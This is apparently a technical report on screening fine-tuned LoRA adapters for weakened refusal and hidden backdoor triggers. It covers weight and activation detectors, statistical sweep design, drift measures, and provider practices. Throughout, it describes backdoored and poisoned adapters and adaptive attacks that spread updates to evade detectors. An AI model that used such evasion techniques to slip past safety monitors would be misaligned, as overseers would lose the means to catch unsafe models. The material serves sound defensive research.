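The researchers calibrated the detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B with various ranks and training lengths. They set the threshold at 0.546, which gave three false alarms. When they applied the detector to 14 harmful adapters that the repair had failed to fix, it flagged only three. Those three came from an adaptive attack that spread the update evenly, and they scored about 0.97. The detector missed ten ordinary harmful fine-tunes and one other adaptive attack. These eleven scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the range of the harmless adapters.

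All 14 adapters had lost refusal, so the detector would also do badly as a general safety check. Further measurements of the participation ratio, which reflects how evenly an update is spread, suggest why. The ratio was 3.6 to 4.0 for rank-16 adapters trained on a hundred harmless examples and 3.4 to 3.5 for those trained on a hundred harmful ones. Ratios for adapters trained on mixtures overlapped with those of the harmless group. How evenly an update is spread is therefore a poor indicator of what the adapter learned. This doesn't contradict Paul, whose classifier relied mostly on the directions of updates, which this detector ignores.

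Some of the adapters that define "normal" for this detector may themselves have lost refusal. All 75 harmless fine-tunes in the reference group used Alpaca data, which weakened refusal in every Llama-3.1-8B adapter that Cao and colleagues trained on it. A provider should choose its reference adapters by how they behave, not by whether their training data look harmless.

### A hidden trigger is a different target

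In research, screening adapters by their weights has worked best for detecting backdoors, in which a trigger in the input sets off the bad behavior. Li and colleagues point out that an attack can cause both a backdoor and a general loss of refusal.

Backdoors and a general weakening of refusal call for different tests. A backdoor links a narrow set of inputs to a specific response, so it may leave a strong, concentrated trace in the weights. Prompting is a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Prompting works well when refusal has weakened in general, since any plain harmful request may reveal the problem. But the weights may look normal in that case, because the same broad change that teaches the model a customer's style can also lower its refusal score.

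In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reported a classifier that distinguished backdoored adapters from benign ones without error on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It uses five statistics, such as the largest singular value and its share of the total, for each of the four attention matrices in one layer of an adapter, which gives 20 numbers in all. For each model, they calibrated the classifier on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind.

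The detector made no errors in 50 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The test also used the same two types of trigger as the calibration. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they acknowledge that one who did could spread the harmful update more widely.

The test provides almost no evidence about detecting safety drift. The benign calibration group for each model included 50 adapters trained on Alpaca and 50 on Dolly, the two datasets that most often weakened refusal in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The classifier was therefore calibrated to pass the kind of adapter most likely to have weakened refusal.

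Results on backdoors also don't always carry over to other models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using a statistic for how much the size of the update varies between matrices. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the statistic's AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did.

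A threshold set for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoors at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32. A provider can fix this by setting a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's file lists its rank. Lelle also tested adapters by their answers to prompts, and this test worked on the other models without recalibration.

### Watching the adapter as it runs

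A provider can use both weights and activations to monitor an adapter while it is in use. This check does process users' requests, though no person has to read them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the strongest output directions from the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. They record how closely activations normally line up with these directions and flag any request that falls outside the usual range.

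On four of five types of backdoored LoRA adapter, the method flagged every conversation that contained a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. On the fifth, which had several triggers, it flagged only 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations they used for calibration.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the adapter's own activations instead. Their method looks at Ax, the short list of numbers that comes out of the "shrink" step, which a multi-tenant server computes anyway. At each adapted matrix, it calculates

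spike score = M × log(1 + M / m)

where M is the largest activation at any token of the prompt and m is the average over all its tokens. If M is 4 and m is 1, the score is 6.4. If the activation is 4 at every token, the score is only 2.8. The score is therefore highest when a few tokens cause a strong reaction, as a trigger phrase tends to do.

Before an adapter goes into use, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5 percent of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. It then rejects any request with an unusually high average score at those matrices. Across 75 backdoored adapters for five models, it rejected 98.49 percent of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.59 percent of those without one. When it monitored every matrix, it rejected only 81.24 percent of prompts with a trigger. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter and checking a prompt about 30 milliseconds.

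LoRAScan's error rate on clean prompts is a problem for a busy service. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, LoRAScan would reject about 340 clean requests for every triggered one it catches. A service could limit the harm from these errors by sending flagged requests to the shared model without the adapter, as it could with a probe's false alarms.

LoRAScan also does nothing about a general loss of refusal. The DeepSeek adapters in the test complied with 24.65 percent of harmful requests that contained no trigger, with or without LoRAScan. Obidov and colleagues say it is a defense against backdoors, not an alignment method. A harmful request without a trigger has no odd phrase for the adapter to react to, so there is no reason to expect a spike.

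### Where weight screening could help

Weight screening is most likely to work at a service that trains all its adapters itself. It can keep the base model, rank, adapted matrices and training method the same for everyone, which removes several of the differences that made detectors fail. It could measure harmful compliance in a few hundred adapters by prompting, fit a classifier to the results, and check the classifier on customers whose adapters were not used to fit it. If the score were even moderately accurate, the service could use it to decide which adapters to test first. It would still test every adapter, so a wrong score would only delay a test.

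The service doesn't know how an uploaded adapter was trained, and the uploader may have designed the file to pass inspection. It is still worth checking that the adapter has the right base model and a plausible size, and running a backdoor detector calibrated for that model and rank. Adapters that pass inspection individually may still be unsafe in combination. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) notes that adding together updates that each look benign can push a model far from its original state.

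## Checking ten thousand adapters on one service

Weight inspection can help a provider decide which adapters to test first, but the provider still has to send harmful requests to each adapted model and judge the answers. On a large service, the hard part is deciding how many requests to send and how many compliant answers should trigger an alarm. The plan below is an illustration with made-up numbers.

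### Three hundred prompts per adapter

Suppose a service runs 10,000 adapters on one shared model, which complies with 2 percent of harmful requests. The provider tests every adapter with the same 300 harmful prompts. An adapter that doesn't change how often the model refuses should give about six compliant answers. Chance will sometimes produce more, so the provider sets the alarm at 18.

If every answer is independent and has the same probability p of being compliant, the binomial formula gives the chance of an alarm:

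P(alarm) = Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 18 to k = 300

C(300, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 300. For p = 0.02, the result is 0.000045. If all 10,000 adapters were as safe as the shared model, one sweep would produce 0.45 false alarms on average. With the alarm threshold at 12 instead of 18, a sweep would produce about 190.

The test catches 99.98 percent of adapters whose true harmful compliance rate is 12 percent. That rate is 10 points above the shared model's, the size of change that Cao and colleagues counted as weakened refusal. The test catches 92 percent of adapters at 8 percent but only a quarter of those at 5 percent, even though they comply with harmful requests two and a half times as often as the shared model.

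One sweep requires 3 million answers, and a judge model has to read all of them. At the testing speed that Guo, Wu and Yiu reported, a sweep would take a pair of A100 processors 1,200 hours, so a weekly sweep would keep more than seven such pairs running continuously. A server that batches many adapters together should be faster.

### A short first test

Most of this work goes into adapters that are fine. The provider can avoid much of it by sending each adapter 100 prompts first, and the other 200 only if at least four answers are compliant. An adapter that complies 2 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of reaching four, so about 1,410 of the 10,000 would get the second set. The total falls to 1.28 million answers.

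The provider could also use part of the saving for a longer second test. In the last column of the table, adapters that reach four compliant answers get 900 more prompts, and the alarm goes off at 40 compliant answers out of 1,000.

| | 300 prompts for everyone | 100 prompts, then 200 more | 100 prompts, then 900 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at 5% harmful compliance | 25% | 23% | 71% |
| Caught at 8% | 92% | 90% | 96% |
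| Caught at 12% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| False alarms per sweep | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Answers per sweep | 3.0 million | 1.28 million | 2.27 million |

The rows for false alarms and answers apply when all the adapters are at 2 percent. The longer second test catches almost three times as many of the mildly weakened adapters as the plain test and uses about a quarter fewer answers. If many adapters had weakened, more of them would go on to the second test and the number of answers needed would rise, but the provider would then have good reason to collect them.

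### What the binomial formula assumes

The figure of 0.45 false alarms depends heavily on the answers being independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are 100 questions in three wordings each, and an adapter always treats the three wordings alike. Then complying with just six questions produces 18 compliant answers. The chance of an alarm for a sound adapter rises to 1.5 percent, or 155 false alarms per sweep. This scenario is realistic because prompt sets such as AdvBench are repetitive.

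Adapters also differ from one another. If half of them comply with 1 percent of harmful requests and half with 3 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but a sweep produces about 23 alarms. Whether these count as false alarms depends partly on the definition, because the adapters at 3 percent are slightly worse than the shared model.

Dependence between adapters can make false alarms occur together, though it doesn't change their average number. If the provider replaces its judge with a stricter one, hundreds of adapters may seem to get worse overnight. Including the shared model, with no adapter, in every sweep would reveal this, because its score would jump too.

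A provider should therefore treat 18 as a starting point and set the threshold from measurements. It could take a few hundred adapters it has already tested at length, run the 300 prompts on them, and see how widely the counts vary. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, safety scores varied with both the random seed and the sampling of answers, so the provider would need to repeat its measurements with the sampling settings its customers get.

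### What one rate can hide

An adapter may weaken refusals on only one subject. Suppose the 300 prompts cover ten subjects, with 30 prompts each. An adapter trained on a shop's correspondence now complies with 30 percent of the fraud prompts and 2 percent of the rest. It would give about 14 compliant answers on average and set off the alarm only about one time in five. A separate alarm at 7 compliant answers within any subject would catch it 84 percent of the time and add fewer than 0.2 false alarms per sweep.

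The choice of prompts matters even more than the threshold. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and found that the resulting model refused 79.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 percent of those in AdvBench. A provider that used only one of these sets could misjudge the adapter. The kind of training data is also a poor predictor of which adapters need testing. Fine-tuning on code removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals but lowered Qwen3-4B's average refusal rate by only 0.3 points.

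Testing with plain harmful prompts won't reveal a backdoor either. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data behind one can look innocent and the finished model can pass its tests. Lelle looked for triggers by putting various phrases in front of test prompts and checking whether any phrase changed the answers unusually often. This test separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, and still caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored ones, with no false alarms, when none did. But with another trigger, made of common words, one of the test's two statistics failed completely. Lelle's adapters classified prompts, so the rates may differ for a chat assistant.

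The sweep should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, too, to measure over-refusal.

### Counting changed decisions

The harmful compliance rate can stay the same while the model's behavior changes. Suppose one version of an adapter complies with six of the 300 prompts and the next version complies with six different ones. The rate is 2 percent both times, but the model now responds differently to 12 prompts.

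Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of this kind of drift:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here gₜ(x) is the type of decision that version t makes on request x, such as answering, declining, or passing the request to a person. The provider estimates D as the share of test requests on which two versions make different types of decisions. In the example, this is 12/300, or 4 percent. Abbas and colleagues recommend measuring D after every update, on both a fixed set of requests and a new set that differs from earlier ones.

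A high D is a reason to look at the changed answers, but it doesn't prove a fault, since some changes are improvements. The measure also misses any change that leaves the type of decision the same. For example, an adapter that begins to give worse medical advice still "answers", so its D can be zero. *RADE* is a conceptual paper without experiments, so nobody has yet shown how well the measure works on adapters.

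Chat services usually sample their answers, so D is greater than zero even when a version is compared with itself. If a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, two samples from the same version will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The provider should measure this baseline first and count only disagreement above it as drift. It should also compute D against the shared model as well as the previous version, because small changes can add up over many updates.

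### A check that generates no text

Generating and judging answers accounts for most of the cost of a sweep. Antonelli and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they developed for test-time training. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of a compliant answer, and measures how well the model predicts those words before and after an update. The measure is perplexity:

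perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. A lower value therefore means that the compliant opening has become more likely. For each question i, Dᵢ is the perplexity before the update minus the perplexity after it. The detector combines the 100 differences into one number:

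d = mean of Dᵢ / standard deviation of Dᵢ

If perplexity falls by 6 on average with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.6. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model, so this update would count as suspicious on Llama3 8B, where the threshold is 0.56, but not on Qwen3 8B, where it is 0.77.

In tests on four models, with updates trained on either harmful or harmless examples, the detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2 percent of the harmless ones. Each model's test had only about 50 updates of each kind, so the true detection rate could be as low as 94 percent. A false alarm rate of 2 percent would mean 200 false alarms among 10,000 harmless adapters. The detector is therefore better suited to choosing which adapters to test next than to blocking them automatically.

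The check is fast because the model only has to read 100 short texts, and the provider can compute the "before" values once for all adapters that stay on the same shared model. The provider could run the check after every update and save the longer tests for adapters with a high d.

The harmful updates in the test came from deliberately harmful examples, while the harmless ones came from math problems and Alpaca. The test therefore doesn't show whether the detector works when ordinary data erodes refusal. Training on a lot of Alpaca data often weakens refusal, so a provider that uses adapters trained this way as its harmless examples could set the threshold too high.

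The method also depends on keeping its questions secret. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew or guessed the questions could train an adapter to evade the detector, but they didn't test adaptive attacks. The paper's questions came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, so a provider would need to write new ones.

### Why a test of the shared model is not enough

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of the shared model's outputs alone, however thorough, can show that its adapted versions will stay safe. A test that could show this would make all this testing unnecessary.

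They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones. They call it robust for a given set of training data if it also stays aligned after one training step of any size on that data. According to their theorem, an aligned model isn't necessarily robust, and no amount of questioning can establish that it is. This holds for any training data, including data unrelated to the forbidden answers.

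Two networks can compute the same outputs from different weights. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input x by two weights, a and b, so its output is abx. A version with a = 1 and b = 1 and a version with a = 4 and b = 0.25 both have ab = 1, so they give the same output for every input and nobody can tell them apart by testing their outputs.

Now both versions take one training step on the same example, with input 1 and desired output 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other one. With a squared-error loss, ½(abx − 2)², and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

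| | a before | b before | Output before | a after | b after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second version | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.025 | 0.65 | 2.62 |

If the output for input 1 were not allowed to exceed 2.5, both versions would pass every possible test before the update, and only the second would fail afterward. A large language model has far more ways to produce the same outputs from different weights. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the amount of bad behavior that can stay hidden in a model this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the model's number of hidden parameters.

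To show that this can happen in real language models, they made fragile versions of two chat models, then gave the ordinary and fragile versions one small training step on harmless data. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench requests that Llama Guard 3 rated safe.

| Model | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly | After a step on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
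| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so a provider choosing between them by test scores would have picked the fragile one. Training on math problems did much less damage, so not every update made these fragile models fail.

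The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces fragile models, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it does. The ordinary versions changed little after one step. Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile models didn't produce exactly the same outputs as the ordinary ones, so a more comprehensive test might have told them apart. For a provider that trained its own shared model, the result is mostly a reason not to be overconfident. It matters more for a provider that builds on weights, or accepts adapters, from a source it doesn't trust.

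Tests of the shared model still provide some information, even though the theorem means they can't guarantee that an adapted model is safe. For example, a shared model that already complies with a quarter of harmful requests is a bad starting point, whatever adapters are added later.

The theorem doesn't count against testing each adapted model either, because it is about predicting a model's behavior after an update from its outputs before the update. A provider that tests the model with the finished adapter attached doesn't have to predict anything, because it is testing the same weights the customer will use. The result applies until the next update, when the provider again faces the problem of predicting behavior from earlier outputs. Before moving all its customers to a new shared model, a provider could also train a few dozen adapters for it on typical customer data and test those.

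### When to test

The theorem and the cost figures together suggest running the shorter checks often, and the longer ones when the weights are new or a shorter check finds a possible problem.

| Event | What the provider runs |
|---|---|
| A customer uploads an adapter or the service trains a first one | The two-stage test, with alarms for each subject, harmless requests, and a search for triggers, all before the adapter goes into use |
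| An adapter gets an update | The perplexity check, changed decisions against both the last version and the shared model, and at least the first 100 prompts |
| The shared model changes | New measurements of the shared model, then the two-stage test for every adapter |
| The test prompts or the judge change | The shared model and a sample of adapters, with both the old and new tests |

Replacing the shared model requires the most checking, because it affects all 10,000 adapters on the same day. An adapter holds corrections to particular weights. If the provider attaches it to different weights, it creates a model that nobody has tested, even if the new shared model and the old combination both passed. The provider will usually have to retrain the adapters anyway for them to work properly.

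Customers can't always avoid such changes. On March 31, 2027, for example, Microsoft plans to retire deployments of fine-tuned models based on one version of GPT-4o.

### What to do after an alarm

Multi-tenant serving makes the first response to a suspect adapter easy, because the server can leave out the adapter's term. While the provider investigates, the customer loses their personal style but still gets answers from the shared model.

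The provider then repeats the test with new prompts. This is worth doing even with a low false alarm rate, because 0.45 false alarms per sweep add up to about 23 in a year of weekly sweeps. If the second test confirms the problem, the provider can restore the last version that passed. That requires keeping old versions, but one version of all 10,000 adapters takes only about 84 GB at the adapter size in the study by Sui and colleagues.

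SafeTune, the library by Seth and colleagues, stores each model as a numbered version that the provider can return to, and releases a new version only if it meets preset safety thresholds. An adapter that has passed still needs to be tested again if the shared model changes.

Restoring an earlier version loses whatever the adapter has learned since, so the provider will often want to retrain it too. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed may be enough if the adapter was barely over the limit. Otherwise, the provider can filter the data or add examples that keep the model close to its original behavior. The retrained adapter has to pass the same test as any other new version. If it keeps failing, it is probably learning something from the customer's data that the provider doesn't want to serve, and a person should review the data with the customer's permission.

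### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

Some companies already test customized models before customers can use them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the company tests every finished fine-tune in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model if the number of failed answers in any category exceeds that category's threshold. It tells the customer which categories failed, and advises customers to run their own evaluations too.

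Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page about GPT-4-era models, describes two checks. The first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and training doesn't start if the scan finds content above a set severity. The second is an automated evaluation that holds simulated conversations with the trained model. Customers can't deploy the model if it gives harmful answers too often, and they can't change the thresholds.

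Microsoft also filters live traffic for both base and fine-tuned models, so the filters still cover a fine-tune that passes the test by luck. Some large customers can apply to change how the company monitors for abuse. In a February post on its security blog, Microsoft (2026) advises teams that adapt models to test safety as well as ability, because a small amount of training data can shift a model's safety without making it less useful.

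These measures are sensible, and the category thresholds help catch an adapter that fails on only one subject. But neither company's description of its test gives the number of prompts, the thresholds or the false alarm rate, so outsiders can't work out how small a drop in refusals the test would catch. Both companies describe testing at the end of a training job, and neither mentions repeating the test later.

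Retraining a model on the same data could change whether it passes a safety check. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety check although an earlier one with the same data, settings and seed had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. The report is one customer's account, and the cause isn't public, but it fits the evidence that such retraining can give a different result.

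OpenAI is also leaving this business. Its self-serve fine-tuning has been closed since May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and since July 2 to those that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A further restriction takes effect on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the platform where customers run their own evaluations is also scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026. Customers who want to keep checking their fine-tunes will need other tools.

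Both companies designed these checks for developers who train a model occasionally. A service with an adapter for every user, updated every week, would need to run them thousands of times as often.

### Private data and private devices

Most of the plan needs no access to what users have written. The test prompts belong to the provider, and the perplexity check reduces each adapter to a single number. An adapter's answers can still be sensitive, because one trained on someone's e-mail may repeat parts of it. The safest approach is to have a program judge the answers and then delete them. Microsoft similarly runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model.

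Keeping only the verdict makes alarms harder to investigate. If a provider knows that an adapter gave 19 compliant answers but can't read them, it can't tell whether the adapter really weakened refusals or the judge misclassified the answers. The provider could keep counts for each subject, which reveal little about the user, and ask for permission before anyone reads the answers.

A test built from the user's own past requests would best show how the adapter behaves in practice, but it would also be the most intrusive. The service could run the comparison inside the user's account and report only the number of changed decisions. Even that number might reveal something if the provider chose requests about a particular topic, so the choice of requests needs rules as well.

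A provider can't check adapters that run on users' own devices. The provider of a hosted service can prevent this by not releasing the weights. For instance, Microsoft doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune for its serverless service. A company that releases weights has to rely on its terms of use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both original and modified versions of its models, but it gives the company no way to detect an adapter that stops a model from refusing harmful requests.

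A phone could run the tests itself. If each of the 300 answers has 100 tokens and the phone generates 20 tokens per second, the full test takes 25 minutes, which is acceptable overnight while the phone charges. The perplexity check would be much quicker. If a new adapter fails, the app could keep the previous one. This would work well against accidental loss, because the owner has no reason to interfere. It wouldn't stop an owner who wants to remove the refusals, since they control the phone and could skip the test or read the private questions stored on it.

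The provider can also assess the training procedure by testing a sample of adapters instead of every one. Suppose 300 volunteers let it test their adapters, and none of the adapters has weakened the model's safety training. The provider can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar users' adapters have done so, because if the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no such adapters among 300 would be just under 5 percent. But volunteers may not be typical, and people with the most unusual or painful histories may be the least likely to share their private adapters.
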